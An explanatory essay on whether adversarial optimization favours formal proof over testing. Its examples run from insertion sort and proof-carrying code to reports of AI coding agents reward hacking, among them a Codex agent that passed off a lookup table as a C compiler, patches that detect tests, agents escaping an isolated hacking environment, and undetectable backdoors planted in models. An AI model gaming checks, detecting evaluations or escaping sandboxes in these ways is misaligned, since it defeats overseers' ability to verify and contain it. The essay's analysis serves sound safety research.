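# Whether Adversarial Optimization Strengthens or Weakens the Case for Proof over Testing

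## Tests, proofs and the difference an adversary makes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as it should. The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers run the program on selected inputs and check the results. A proof covers every input, including those the engineers did not test, but only within a formal description of what the program must do and of the machine that runs it.

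Choosing between testing and proof is harder when the thing being checked comes from a system that searches for whatever will pass. This search is called adversarial optimization, and it can favour results that pass a check without meeting its purpose, even if nobody intends this. The generator is the system that produces the program, plan or proof. Optimization pressure is the strength of the search, which can be measured by the number of candidates tried or by the skill of the searcher. Some people hold that this pressure makes proof more valuable, because a proof leaves no input unchecked for the search to find. Others hold that the search will move to whatever the proof assumes.

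### One sorting function, tested and proved

A function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order is small enough to show all the parts. Insertion sort, shown below, takes the entries one at a time and moves each to the left until its left neighbour is no larger.

```
sort(a):
    for k from 1 to length(a) - 1:
        i = k
        while i > 0 and a[i-1] > a[i]:
            swap a[i-1] and a[i]
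            i = i - 1
    return a
```

A test is a single run of a program on an input whose right answer is known. A test of a sorting program might put in 3, 1, 2 and check that 1, 2, 3 comes back. A careful engineer would also test an empty list, repeated entries and negative numbers.

A specification is a formal statement of what the system being checked must or must not do. A specification for sorting has two requirements. For any input list, each entry of the output must be no larger than the next, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

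A proof derives the specification from the program's text, usually by means of an invariant. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an invariant as a property that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. For insertion sort, the invariant is that before round k the first k entries are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the original. Before round 1 this is trivial, since one entry is always in order. During a round the function only swaps neighbours, so the list remains a rearrangement. The new entry moves left past larger entries and stops at the first that is not larger, so the first k + 1 entries end up in order. After the last round, those entries are the whole list. Half a page of reasoning can cover infinitely many lists because it doesn't depend on the contents of any particular one.

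The argument did use some facts about the machine. It assumed that memory keeps its contents and that comparison is consistent, so that if a is no larger than b, and b is no larger than c, then a is no larger than c. These facts belong to the world model, the formal description of the machine, users and surroundings within which a proof holds, and they can fail. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a case of his own in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969). When he and his colleagues implemented the language ALGOL 60, they let the machine treat two real numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit stored. This meant that a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed a = c, and they soon reversed the decision. Suppose "greater than" had followed the same rule, and insertion sort had been used to put three numbers in ascending order. If the numbers started in descending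 order, so close together that neighbours counted as equal but the first and last did not, the sort would have left the largest in front. The proof would have remained valid, but its assumption about comparison would have been false on that machine. Dijkstra advised stating at the start which properties of the machine a proof relies on, and requiring as few as possible.

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, one such system, a small trusted core called the kernel does this. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the sorting function, it includes both halves of the specification, the assumptions about comparison and memory, the kernel, and the compiler that turns the program's text into machine instructions. Kang and Kim group the contents of the trusted base under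 four headings: the soundness of the checker, the consistency of the logical theory, the adequacy of the definitions (including the specification), and the fit between the model and the deployed system. A safety proof depends on all four but establishes none of them. Pure mathematics also depends on the first three, while the fourth arises only because someone deploys the program.

### Accidents and opponents

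Dijkstra began his case against testing by counting possible inputs. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which allows 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, and any feasible sample would have left whole classes of critical multiplications untried. This led to his best-known remark, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The sorting function has far more possible inputs than the multiplier, since a list of just ten 32-bit numbers can take 2^320 forms. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark has exceptions, because one can try every input when the set of inputs is finite and small enough. Kang and Kim would count such a check as a proof, provided someone knows that the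 list of cases is complete.

This argument doesn't require an adversary. The errors are accidental, so where they occur is unrelated to the tests or to the harm they might do. Dijkstra also gives a rough formula for large programs: if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. The formula makes sense if faults occur independently, as accidental ones might. Dijkstra adds that a multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but must get all of them right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. If errors are accidental, a rare enough fault will probably never matter, but rarity no longer offers that protection when an opponent chooses the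 multiplications.

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) gave this contrast its usual name. The paper distinguishes the ordinary engineer's problem, which it calls programming Murphy's computer, from the problem of a network under an adversary's control. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes Murphy's computer as one on which programs must cope with random errors and mistakes. Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

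One of their examples is a bank fraud. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the money. Genuine cards would have passed any number of tests, and random damage to a strip would hardly ever have produced another customer's valid account number, so the fault was very unlikely to appear unless someone looked for it.

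Anderson and Needham found the same pattern in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other. Even protocols of perhaps five messages had flaws that went unnoticed for years. One that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham himself had designed with Schroeder, lasted seventeen years before Gavin Lowe broke it. In Lowe's attack, Alice opens a session with Charlie, who relays her messages to Bob and so passes himself off as Alice. Honest users would have had no reason to notice anything wrong. The flaw was repaired by putting the parties' names inside the messages. Attackers also have a much lighter burden than defenders because, as Kang and Kim put it in logical terms, safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps, while an attacker needs one exploit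 that works.

The most famous quarrel over program proofs was mostly about honest mistakes rather than malice. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by retelling it, using it and catching one another's mistakes, and that nobody would ever do this for the 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They added that the step from an informal requirement to a formal program must itself be informal, and that a match between program and specification has value only if people derive the two independently. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objected instead that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure. Paulson (2025), in a critical retelling titled *The philosophical problem of induction, and the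 problem of Fetzer*, explains the objection as being that a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so a proof in the abstract could not guarantee what happens there. De Millo and colleagues considered real programs imperfect because they are complex human artifacts, and mentioned malice only in a passing reference to pranks and vandalism, while Fetzer's gap between logic and hardware would exist even if nobody meant any harm.

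### Three kinds of pressure

"Adversarial" covers several situations that put pressure on a check in different ways. The mildest is blind selection among candidates. If someone produces ten thousand random variants of the sorting function, using no information about the tests, and keeps those that pass twenty tests, the survivors will still include functions that are right on those twenty lists and wrong on others. The selection cannot separate these from the correct ones. De Millo and colleagues described something close to this among well-meaning people: a program fails, someone changes it with the specification in view, or changes the specification with the program in view, and the process repeats. This is also a search for a pass, and they saw that it destroys the independence of program and specification.

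A generator that aims to pass while doing something else exerts a second kind of pressure, because it can use information about the check. It might produce a sorting function that returns the list unsorted only when the first entry is one particular 64-bit number. A random test has one chance in 2^64 of hitting that number, so running more random tests doesn't help.

The third kind comes from an outside attacker who picks inputs to a finished system. The program is fixed, and its author may be entirely honest. On the machine that treats numbers as equal when they are merely close, ordinary data would seldom contain three numbers at just the wrong distances from each other, but an attacker would send only data that did.

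Passing a check without doing the work and attacking a system by choosing its inputs can occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated environment. According to the company's report, as Kang and Kim relate it, most of the agents cheated to obtain the flag for their task (the token that marks an exercise as solved), so they passed the check without doing the work. Agents also escaped the environment, whose isolation OpenAI had tested and validated, by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities. With respect to the environment, they were outside attackers choosing its inputs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

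The differences matter for proof because each kind of pressure can exploit different parts of the trusted base. An outside attacker acts after the checker has accepted the proof, so it must find a way the real system differs from the world model. A generator that supplies both program and proof can exploit such a difference too, as well as a gap in the specification or a bug in the kernel. Given enough candidates, blind selection can find any of these by chance.

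Kang and Kim stress that a deductive checker settles each candidate without regard to how the generator arrived at it. A sound proof that a particular sorting function is correct therefore holds even if a malicious system wrote the function. The proof gives no assurance about the next function from the same source. That would require showing that the generator returns a correct function for every possible request, which is far harder to state, let alone prove, for a large neural network. The guaranteed safe AI proposal relies on checking an AI's outputs against a specification and a world model before they take effect. The distinction between checking an output and checking its generator is sharp for a sorting function but blurs when the output is itself an agent that will go on making choices, since its specification then has to cover everything it might do. Confining the generator in a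 sandbox is another option, but it does not avoid the problem, because, as Kang and Kim observe, it replaces a claim about the program with the claim that every path out passes through the monitor.

### The relative question and the absolute question

Every check has an accepted-but-unsafe set, which contains the candidates that pass it but are unsafe in the world. For tests of the sorting function, these are the functions that are right on the test lists but harmful on others. For proofs, they are the functions that pass because of an error or omission in the trusted base. Adversarial optimization matters because it can produce candidates from this set more often than chance would.

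The relative question is whether pressure widens proof's lead over testing, which matters to someone choosing between the methods. The absolute question is whether pressure lowers the assurance a proof gives, which matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the system at all. An answer to one doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. Suppose that without pressure, 5 per cent of the programs that pass the tests are unsafe, compared with 1 per cent of those with accepted proofs, and that under pressure the figures rise to 60 and 20 per cent. Proof's advantage has grown from 4 percentage points to 40, but an accepted proof gives much less assurance than it did. Even the relative answer depends on the measure, because the ratio between the two failure rates has fallen from five to three.

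The confusion is older than the present dispute. Fetzer was answering the absolute question when he denied that verification could, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of performance. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that had published him, replied that he had mistaken the purpose of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Neither position settles whether an engineer should prefer a proof to a test.

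The protocol work is an early case where both questions arise with a real opponent. Anderson and Needham credit formal methods with finding many flaws, in a field where faulty protocols had stood in print for a decade or more. They also report that the more complex tools of the time seemed completely unable to handle key spoofing, in which the attacker finds a new key that decrypts an existing ciphertext to a different message. In their experience, most of the work was writing the protocol down formally, after which any bug was usually obvious.

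## Why passing tests means less when something is searching for a pass

Without an adversary, a run of clean tests lets an engineer put a likely upper limit on a program's failure rate. Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the engineer draws n test inputs independently from the same stream. All n tests pass with probability (1 - p)^n, which is close to e^(-pn) when p is small. Since e^(-3) is about 0.05, a program with a failure rate above 3/n would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time. After n clean tests, the engineer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 0.6 per cent after 500 tests. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it when a trial with more than 30 participants has found no case of a suspected harm.

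The rule works only if the test inputs resemble the real ones and the programmer finished the program before anyone drew the test inputs. It also bounds only how often the program fails, so a program within that bound could still fail catastrophically.

Even under these friendly conditions, testing can't demonstrate very high reliability. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10^10 hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered using the history of repairs, since a program's failure rate usually falls as programmers remove bugs. Extrapolating from six experimental programs,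 they estimated that the last bug to be removed before each program met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli also point out that the probability in these calculations comes only from the inputs the software happens to receive, because software doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the first day. An adversary can interfere with the randomness of those inputs.

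### Selection without any cunning

A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs passes 500 random tests with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.66 per cent, so seeing a single program pass is good reason to think its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Now suppose a generator produces 1,000 programs, each failing on its own 1 per cent of inputs, and keeps those that pass. On average, about 6.6 will pass. If the batch also contained ten correct programs, about 40 per cent of those that passed would be bad. If it contained only one, about 87 per cent would be.

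Selection also favours programs with rare faults. A program that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs passes the same 500 tests about 61 per cent of the time, roughly ninety times as often as one that fails on 1 per cent. The unsafe programs that are accepted therefore tend to have faults that are hard to find with more tests of the same kind.

More tests can compensate for this. If N candidates all have failure rates above p, the chance that any of them passes n tests is at most N × (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a ceiling on the failure rate of about (3 + ln N)/n, compared with 3/n for a single candidate. With 500 tests, going from one candidate to 1,000 raises the ceiling from 0.6 to about 2 per cent, and bringing it back down to 0.6 takes about 1,650 tests. A million candidates would require about 2,800. Because the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number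 of candidates, a tester who faces only blind selection should be able to run enough of them.

The formula holds only if the candidates do not depend on the tests. A generator that is told only that its last try failed, and stops at its first pass, still meets this condition, because it could have listed all its tries in advance. Coding agents usually get much more information, such as the score, which tests failed and often the text of the tests. A program that stores the right answer to every test is certain to pass them all and can be wrong on every other input. The formula cannot account for this with any value of N.

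Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran simple search programs against answer checkers of the kind developers use to reward language models in training. Ray deliberately put realistic mistakes into the checkers. One arithmetic checker took the first number in a response as the answer, whatever came after it. A search that kept and varied high-scoring responses ended with an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15 per cent of its responses. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the acceptance rate was 76 per cent. In 94 of 100 trials, a search needed at most two queries to find a wrong answer that passed. This is not very surprising, because the faulty checker accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers in Ray's main test.

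The damage can be small when a weak model is trained against tests that people use in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small language model twice on the same 250 short programming tasks. The first version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the second for passing a replacement set of about 105 per task. Under the original tests, 8.4 percentage points of reward went to programs that failed the stricter set. Zhang audited these 2,821 passes and found that about 48 per cent were wrong programs, while the rest had more to do with quirks of the tests. Yet the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on tasks held back from training, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

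Zhang argues that the weak tests were selecting mistakes the model already made. The untrained model produced the same wrong programs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. This fits the blind-selection arithmetic rather well. However, the evidence covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale.

### A fault with a secret key

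The sorting function from the earlier example fails only when the list starts with one particular number. If that number has 128 bits, a tester running a billion random tests a second for the present age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding it. The 3/n rule still holds, since the failure rate on random inputs is almost zero, but that rate doesn't measure the risk from somebody who knows the special input and can type it in.

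Reading the program might reveal the special number, but a careful saboteur would hide it. The program could store only a cryptographic hash of the number (a scrambled version that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) and compare each input's hash with it. An inspector would then see that some input triggers special behaviour but could not work out which.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turned this idea into theorems about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but this check will miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare in ordinary data. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get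 an application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a new message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The saboteur adds a signature check to the original classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever the saboteur wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), no efficient tester who can only query the model can tell it from the original. Someone with the full code may well notice the signature check, but still cannot find an input on which the two models differ.

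The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The saboteur follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every feature, and therefore the decision. For networks that use cosine functions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding the backdoor is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. For a similar network built from ReLU units, which are common and simpler, the proof assumes that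 sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard.

The second construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues present as a proof of concept, does not cover most modern networks, because these adjust all their layers by gradient descent. The theorems also concern a deliberate saboteur and give no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce such a trigger. But they do establish that no practical amount of black-box testing can rule out a fault of this kind.

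A newer result narrows the ways a saboteur could get this protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If some number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Such an attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

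This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose saboteur writes the weights directly or chooses the random numbers. It also doesn't help much with testing before release, because the defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from attack exercises or from analyzing past incidents, and a random tester facing a well-hidden trigger would have none.

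### What coding agents do with visible tests

The lookup-table program that passes every test and does nothing else has a real counterpart. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features as a user would, without adding requirements. For every task, a reference program passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues used the difference between the two scores to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check used as a goal or training signal without doing the intended task.

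One of the tasks was to write a compiler for the language C. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run replaced the genuine compiler with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

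Almost every agent came close to a perfect visible score, so the visible tests could barely distinguish good work from bad. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Extra search steps did not reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it.

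Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too broad, since they report that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical case was a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Its features had been written separately, so grouping could not find columns that came from joining two tables. That looks more like unfinished engineering than cheating, and stronger models did less of it. The pass is misleading either way, so the distinction hardly matters to someone relying on the tests, but it matters a lot for predictions about more capable systems, because greater skill should reduce unfinished work but could make deliberate exploits better.

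An earlier version of the study, included in the paper's appendix, varied the amount of search directly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The public score measured each program alone, while a private score measured the training of a whole model that used it. The gap between public and private success rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may also be innocent, because a real improvement to one small part can easily be too small to notice in the running time of the whole.

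Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked instead how easily a system trying to cheat could pass existing tests. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports, in which an agent must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes the tests. Rajan told Anthropic's Claude models to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. The models saw the relevant tests and, in the main runs, the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which they were told not to copy. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

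| Attacker in Rajan's audit | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the correct fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the correct fix (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were identical in every row, so the share of tasks they protect depends heavily on the attacker. The headline figures probably overstate how many patches are wrong, since a patch can differ from the official fix on some obscure input and still be a legitimate repair. The last column is more reliable, and the newer model's rate there is still more than double the older one's. The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's twelve software projects.

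When Rajan withheld the correct fix, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix itself, even though the attacking model had been told to cheat. Rajan notes that the model may have reproduced the fixes from its training data. Alternatively, the shortest patch that passes may often be the right one for a small bug, in which case optimizing for a pass will sometimes produce a correct fix.

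The rates are lower when nobody asks for cheating. Rajan examined 873 patches from a public collection that developers had used to train a coding agent, all included because they passed tests. About 19 per cent behaved differently from the official fix on a case the task described, and a language model reviewing the differences classified 6.9 per cent of the 873 as wrong repairs. One of these wrong repairs checked for the exact path that the test would use and skipped it.

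### Telling a test from the real thing

That patch behaved differently under test than in use. Another patch in the training collection identified which random seeds the tests were using and returned precomputed answers from a table. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, one patch checked the list of running functions for two test functions and changed its behaviour if it found either. Researchers usually call an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A program can behave differently under test without any awareness, as long as some feature distinguishes tests from real use.

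As a simple case, suppose a system recognizes a fraction r of tests and always behaves well on those, but fails with probability p on other tests and in real use. Each test then exposes a failure with probability (1 - r)p, so n clean tests limit only that product, and the 3/n rule's ceiling on p rises to 3/(n(1 - r)). With 500 clean tests, the ceiling is 0.6 per cent if the system recognizes none of them, 6 per cent if it recognizes 90 per cent, and 60 per cent if it recognizes 99 per cent. If it recognizes every test, there is no ceiling. Running more tests helps as long as r is below 1, but at 99 per cent recognition the tester needs a hundred times as many for the same assurance.

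The calculation assumes that the system never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes did, it would behave well on those occasions too, and the true failure rate would be lower than p. A tester can try to make such mistakes more likely by building tests from records of real use. This is difficult when the dangerous behaviour needs real money, real patients or an open network, because a tester who cannot supply these has to imitate them, and the system may detect the imitation.

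### Testers who search too

Defenders of testing can reasonably object that the argument so far compares a capable generator with a lazy tester. Testers can keep some tests secret, generate difficult inputs automatically and use search themselves.

Secret tests are very effective against memorization. The fake C compiler failed completely on programs that weren't in its table. If the generator has no information about the hidden tests, the condition behind the 3/n rule holds again, and the rule limits the failure rate on inputs like the hidden ones. Each use weakens the protection a little, because a developer who picks the candidate with the best hidden score has begun to optimize for that score. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a few such choices do little harm, provided nobody passes the details back to the generator.

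Showing the agent more thorough tests works less well. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They also examined a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed the whole collection and 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so the developers had never tested for this. Nobody seems to have cheated, and a hidden collection that also lacked invalid programs would have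 missed the problem too.

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, often deliberately awkward ones. Ray recommends fuzzing the checker before training begins, to find wrong answers that it accepts. In Ray's trial, a faulty checker for small programs accepted 55 per cent of wrong submissions. It still accepted 26 per cent after it stopped giving credit for just printing the expected text, and none once it also ran hidden tests. Ray notes that the last result covers only the generated cases. A fuzzer finds the kinds of mistakes its author thought to generate, and a more varied generator may find others.

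The most ambitious approach is to search for a failure in each solution separately. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that reads a passing solution, looks for requirements the solution may have violated, and writes new tests for them. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. Rajan reports that these tests refuted 34.4 per cent of 4,487 passing solutions on five benchmarks.

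It is hard to say how many of those were really wrong. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, *TestJack* refuted 43.5 per cent of passing solutions, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9 per cent. The two studies used different models and solutions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Rajan also found that about 40 per cent of the 1,344 patches behaved differently from the reference on some stated requirement, before a series of strict reviews cut the number to 12. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about which differences count as errors. The tester can't settle that by searching more, because somebody has to decide what the task required.

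Automated testers also make many mistakes. In Rajan's first attempt at repairing weak tests, 61.9 per cent of the new tests written by a language model rejected the correct fix. Running every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch catches such errors. Using this check, Rajan later produced working tests against 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training collection. The check requires a correct solution, which benchmarks have but a company asking an agent for a new program usually doesn't.

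Repairing checkers does make cheating harder. Rajan cites a project in which one AI system attacked a benchmark's checkers while another repaired them, and a strong model's success rate at cheating fell from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring tasks, but Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed for 23 of the 100 tasks sampled. Testing did best on a benchmark of scientific tasks, where an agent with up to an hour for each attempt failed to cheat on any of 61 tasks. Rajan then deliberately spoiled correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or replacing some with invalid values, and five of the 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had attacked four of those five and missed the weakness each time, so a failed attack is rather weak evidence that a check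 is sound.

On this evidence, testers who search can recover much of the assurance lost to optimization pressure, at least against memorized answers and careless shortcuts. This protection lasts only while the tester searches about as well as the generator, and the jump from 22.4 to 57.8 per cent on unchanged tests came solely from using a newer attacker. Testers have some advantages, since they can act after the generator, keep secrets and inspect the finished program.

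A keyed backdoor removes most of those advantages. To find an input that sets off the signature-based version, a tester would have to forge a digital signature, which is supposed to be infeasible for anyone. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) continues this approach. One such defence adds different random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This works if the change that activates the backdoor is small compared with the noise, but a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

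## What a proof takes out of the optimizer's reach

Unlike a test, a proof of safety can rule out a keyed backdoor without anyone finding the input that triggers it. This is the main reason for thinking that optimization pressure makes proof more valuable, and the argument goes as follows:

1. An optimizer can exploit a check only by finding a candidate that passes the check and is unsafe.
2. Any feasible set of tests leaves some inputs untried, so a program can pass every test and still be unsafe on one of those inputs.
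3. A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input and in every run that the world model allows.
4. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them and however many attempts it took.
5. The specification rules out everything unsafe, and the real system does nothing that the world model leaves out.
6. Therefore an accepted program has no unsafe input, and the optimizer has nothing left to exploit.

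The first four steps support the narrower conclusion that no input within the world model can make an accepted program violate its specification. Concluding that the program is safe in the real world also requires step 5, the step most critics of proof attack.

### An invariant that covers every run

In step 3, a finite proof covers every run of a program, even if there are infinitely many. A small program shows how this is possible. It stores items in a buffer with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. Before storing each item, the program takes a whole number k of up to 128 bits from the user and moves k slots forward, returning to slot 0 after slot 7.

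```
i = 0
repeat forever:
    read k
    i = (i + k) mod 8
    buffer[i] = next item
```

If the index i reached 8, the program would write past the end of the buffer and overwrite whatever is stored there, which is a common way for attackers to take over a program. A single step has 2^128 possible inputs and the program runs forever, so nobody could test every run.

The invariant is that i is a whole number from 0 to 7. The proof has three parts:

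- The invariant holds at the start, because i is 0.
- Every step preserves it. The step replaces i with the remainder of i + k on division by 8, and if i + k is not negative, that remainder is always a whole number from 0 to 7.
- It excludes the violation, because every number from 0 to 7 is below 8.

Suppose some run did reach a bad index. The first bad index in that run could not be the starting one, so a single step must have produced it from a good index, and the second part of the proof rules this out. This argument does not depend on the length of the run or the numbers the user chose, so it applies equally to a careless user and to an attacker who picks every k carefully.

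In this program the new index is safe whatever the old one was. More often, a step is safe only because the invariant held before it. If the program added 1 each time and went back to 0 on reaching exactly 8, an index that somehow became 9 would keep growing. That program is still safe, but the second part of the proof has to use the fact that i was at most 7 before the step.

The example also shows that a proof can miss an attack if its rules for arithmetic differ from the programming language's. In C, the remainder of -3 on division by 8 is -3. If the program accepted negative numbers, a user could start with -3 and make it write in front of the buffer. A proof that followed C's rule would fail at the second part, and the programmer would have to make the program reject negative numbers. A proof that followed the usual mathematical rule, under which the remainder is 5, would succeed even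 though the attack still worked.

A keyed backdoor also fails at the second part. Suppose a saboteur adds a line that sets i to 1,000 whenever the hash of k equals a stored value. A proof has to cover that line too, and since 1,000 is outside the permitted range, the prover would have to show that no k has the stored hash. This is false, because the saboteur knows one that does. So no valid proof exists, and a sound checker will never accept the program, even though nobody else has found the key.

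This protection also makes the checker reject some harmless programs. If no k matched the stored value, the program would be safe, but proving this would probably be infeasible. To get a program accepted, a generator has to write one that it can prove safe.

### Why nobody has to trust the generator

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) made this into a method for running programs from strangers. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own memory. The supplier sends machine code along with any loop invariants and a proof that the code obeys the policy. The owner's computer then derives a logical formula from the code that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. A small checker confirms that the supplier's proof is a proof of that formula.

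The owner's computer derives the formula from the code it is about to run, so the supplier cannot substitute a proof of something easier. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the formula will usually change and the old proof will fail. If the proof remains valid, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature identifies the supplier but gives no information about what the code does. The supplier also does the hard work, since finding a proof can take great ingenuity while checking it is mechanical. Necula and Peter Lee had already tried the idea in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to select network traffic.

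Mathematicians now rely on the same division of labour. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. That confidence depended on the soundness of the checker, not on Claude's honesty or how Claude had found the argument. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages to compare their results.

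With n tests and N candidates, the ceiling on the failure rate is about (3 + ln N)/n, so more candidates require more tests. With a sound proof checker, the guarantee doesn't depend on N. If a generator fails to prove its program safe a million times and then succeeds, the proof is as good as if it had been the first attempt. Heavy search can weaken the guarantee only if the trusted base has a fault, which a million attempts are more likely to hit than one.

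### What a better search can and cannot settle

In their November 2026 preprint, Kang and Kim explain the contrast between tests and proofs by asking what it takes to establish different kinds of claim. The claim that a program has an exploit, which logicians call a Σ₁ claim, needs only one example, called a witness. Anyone can check a proposed witness by running the program on that input for a stated number of steps and seeing whether it violates the specification. The claim that a program has no exploit, a Π₁ claim, covers every input and every number of steps, so no single run can establish it.

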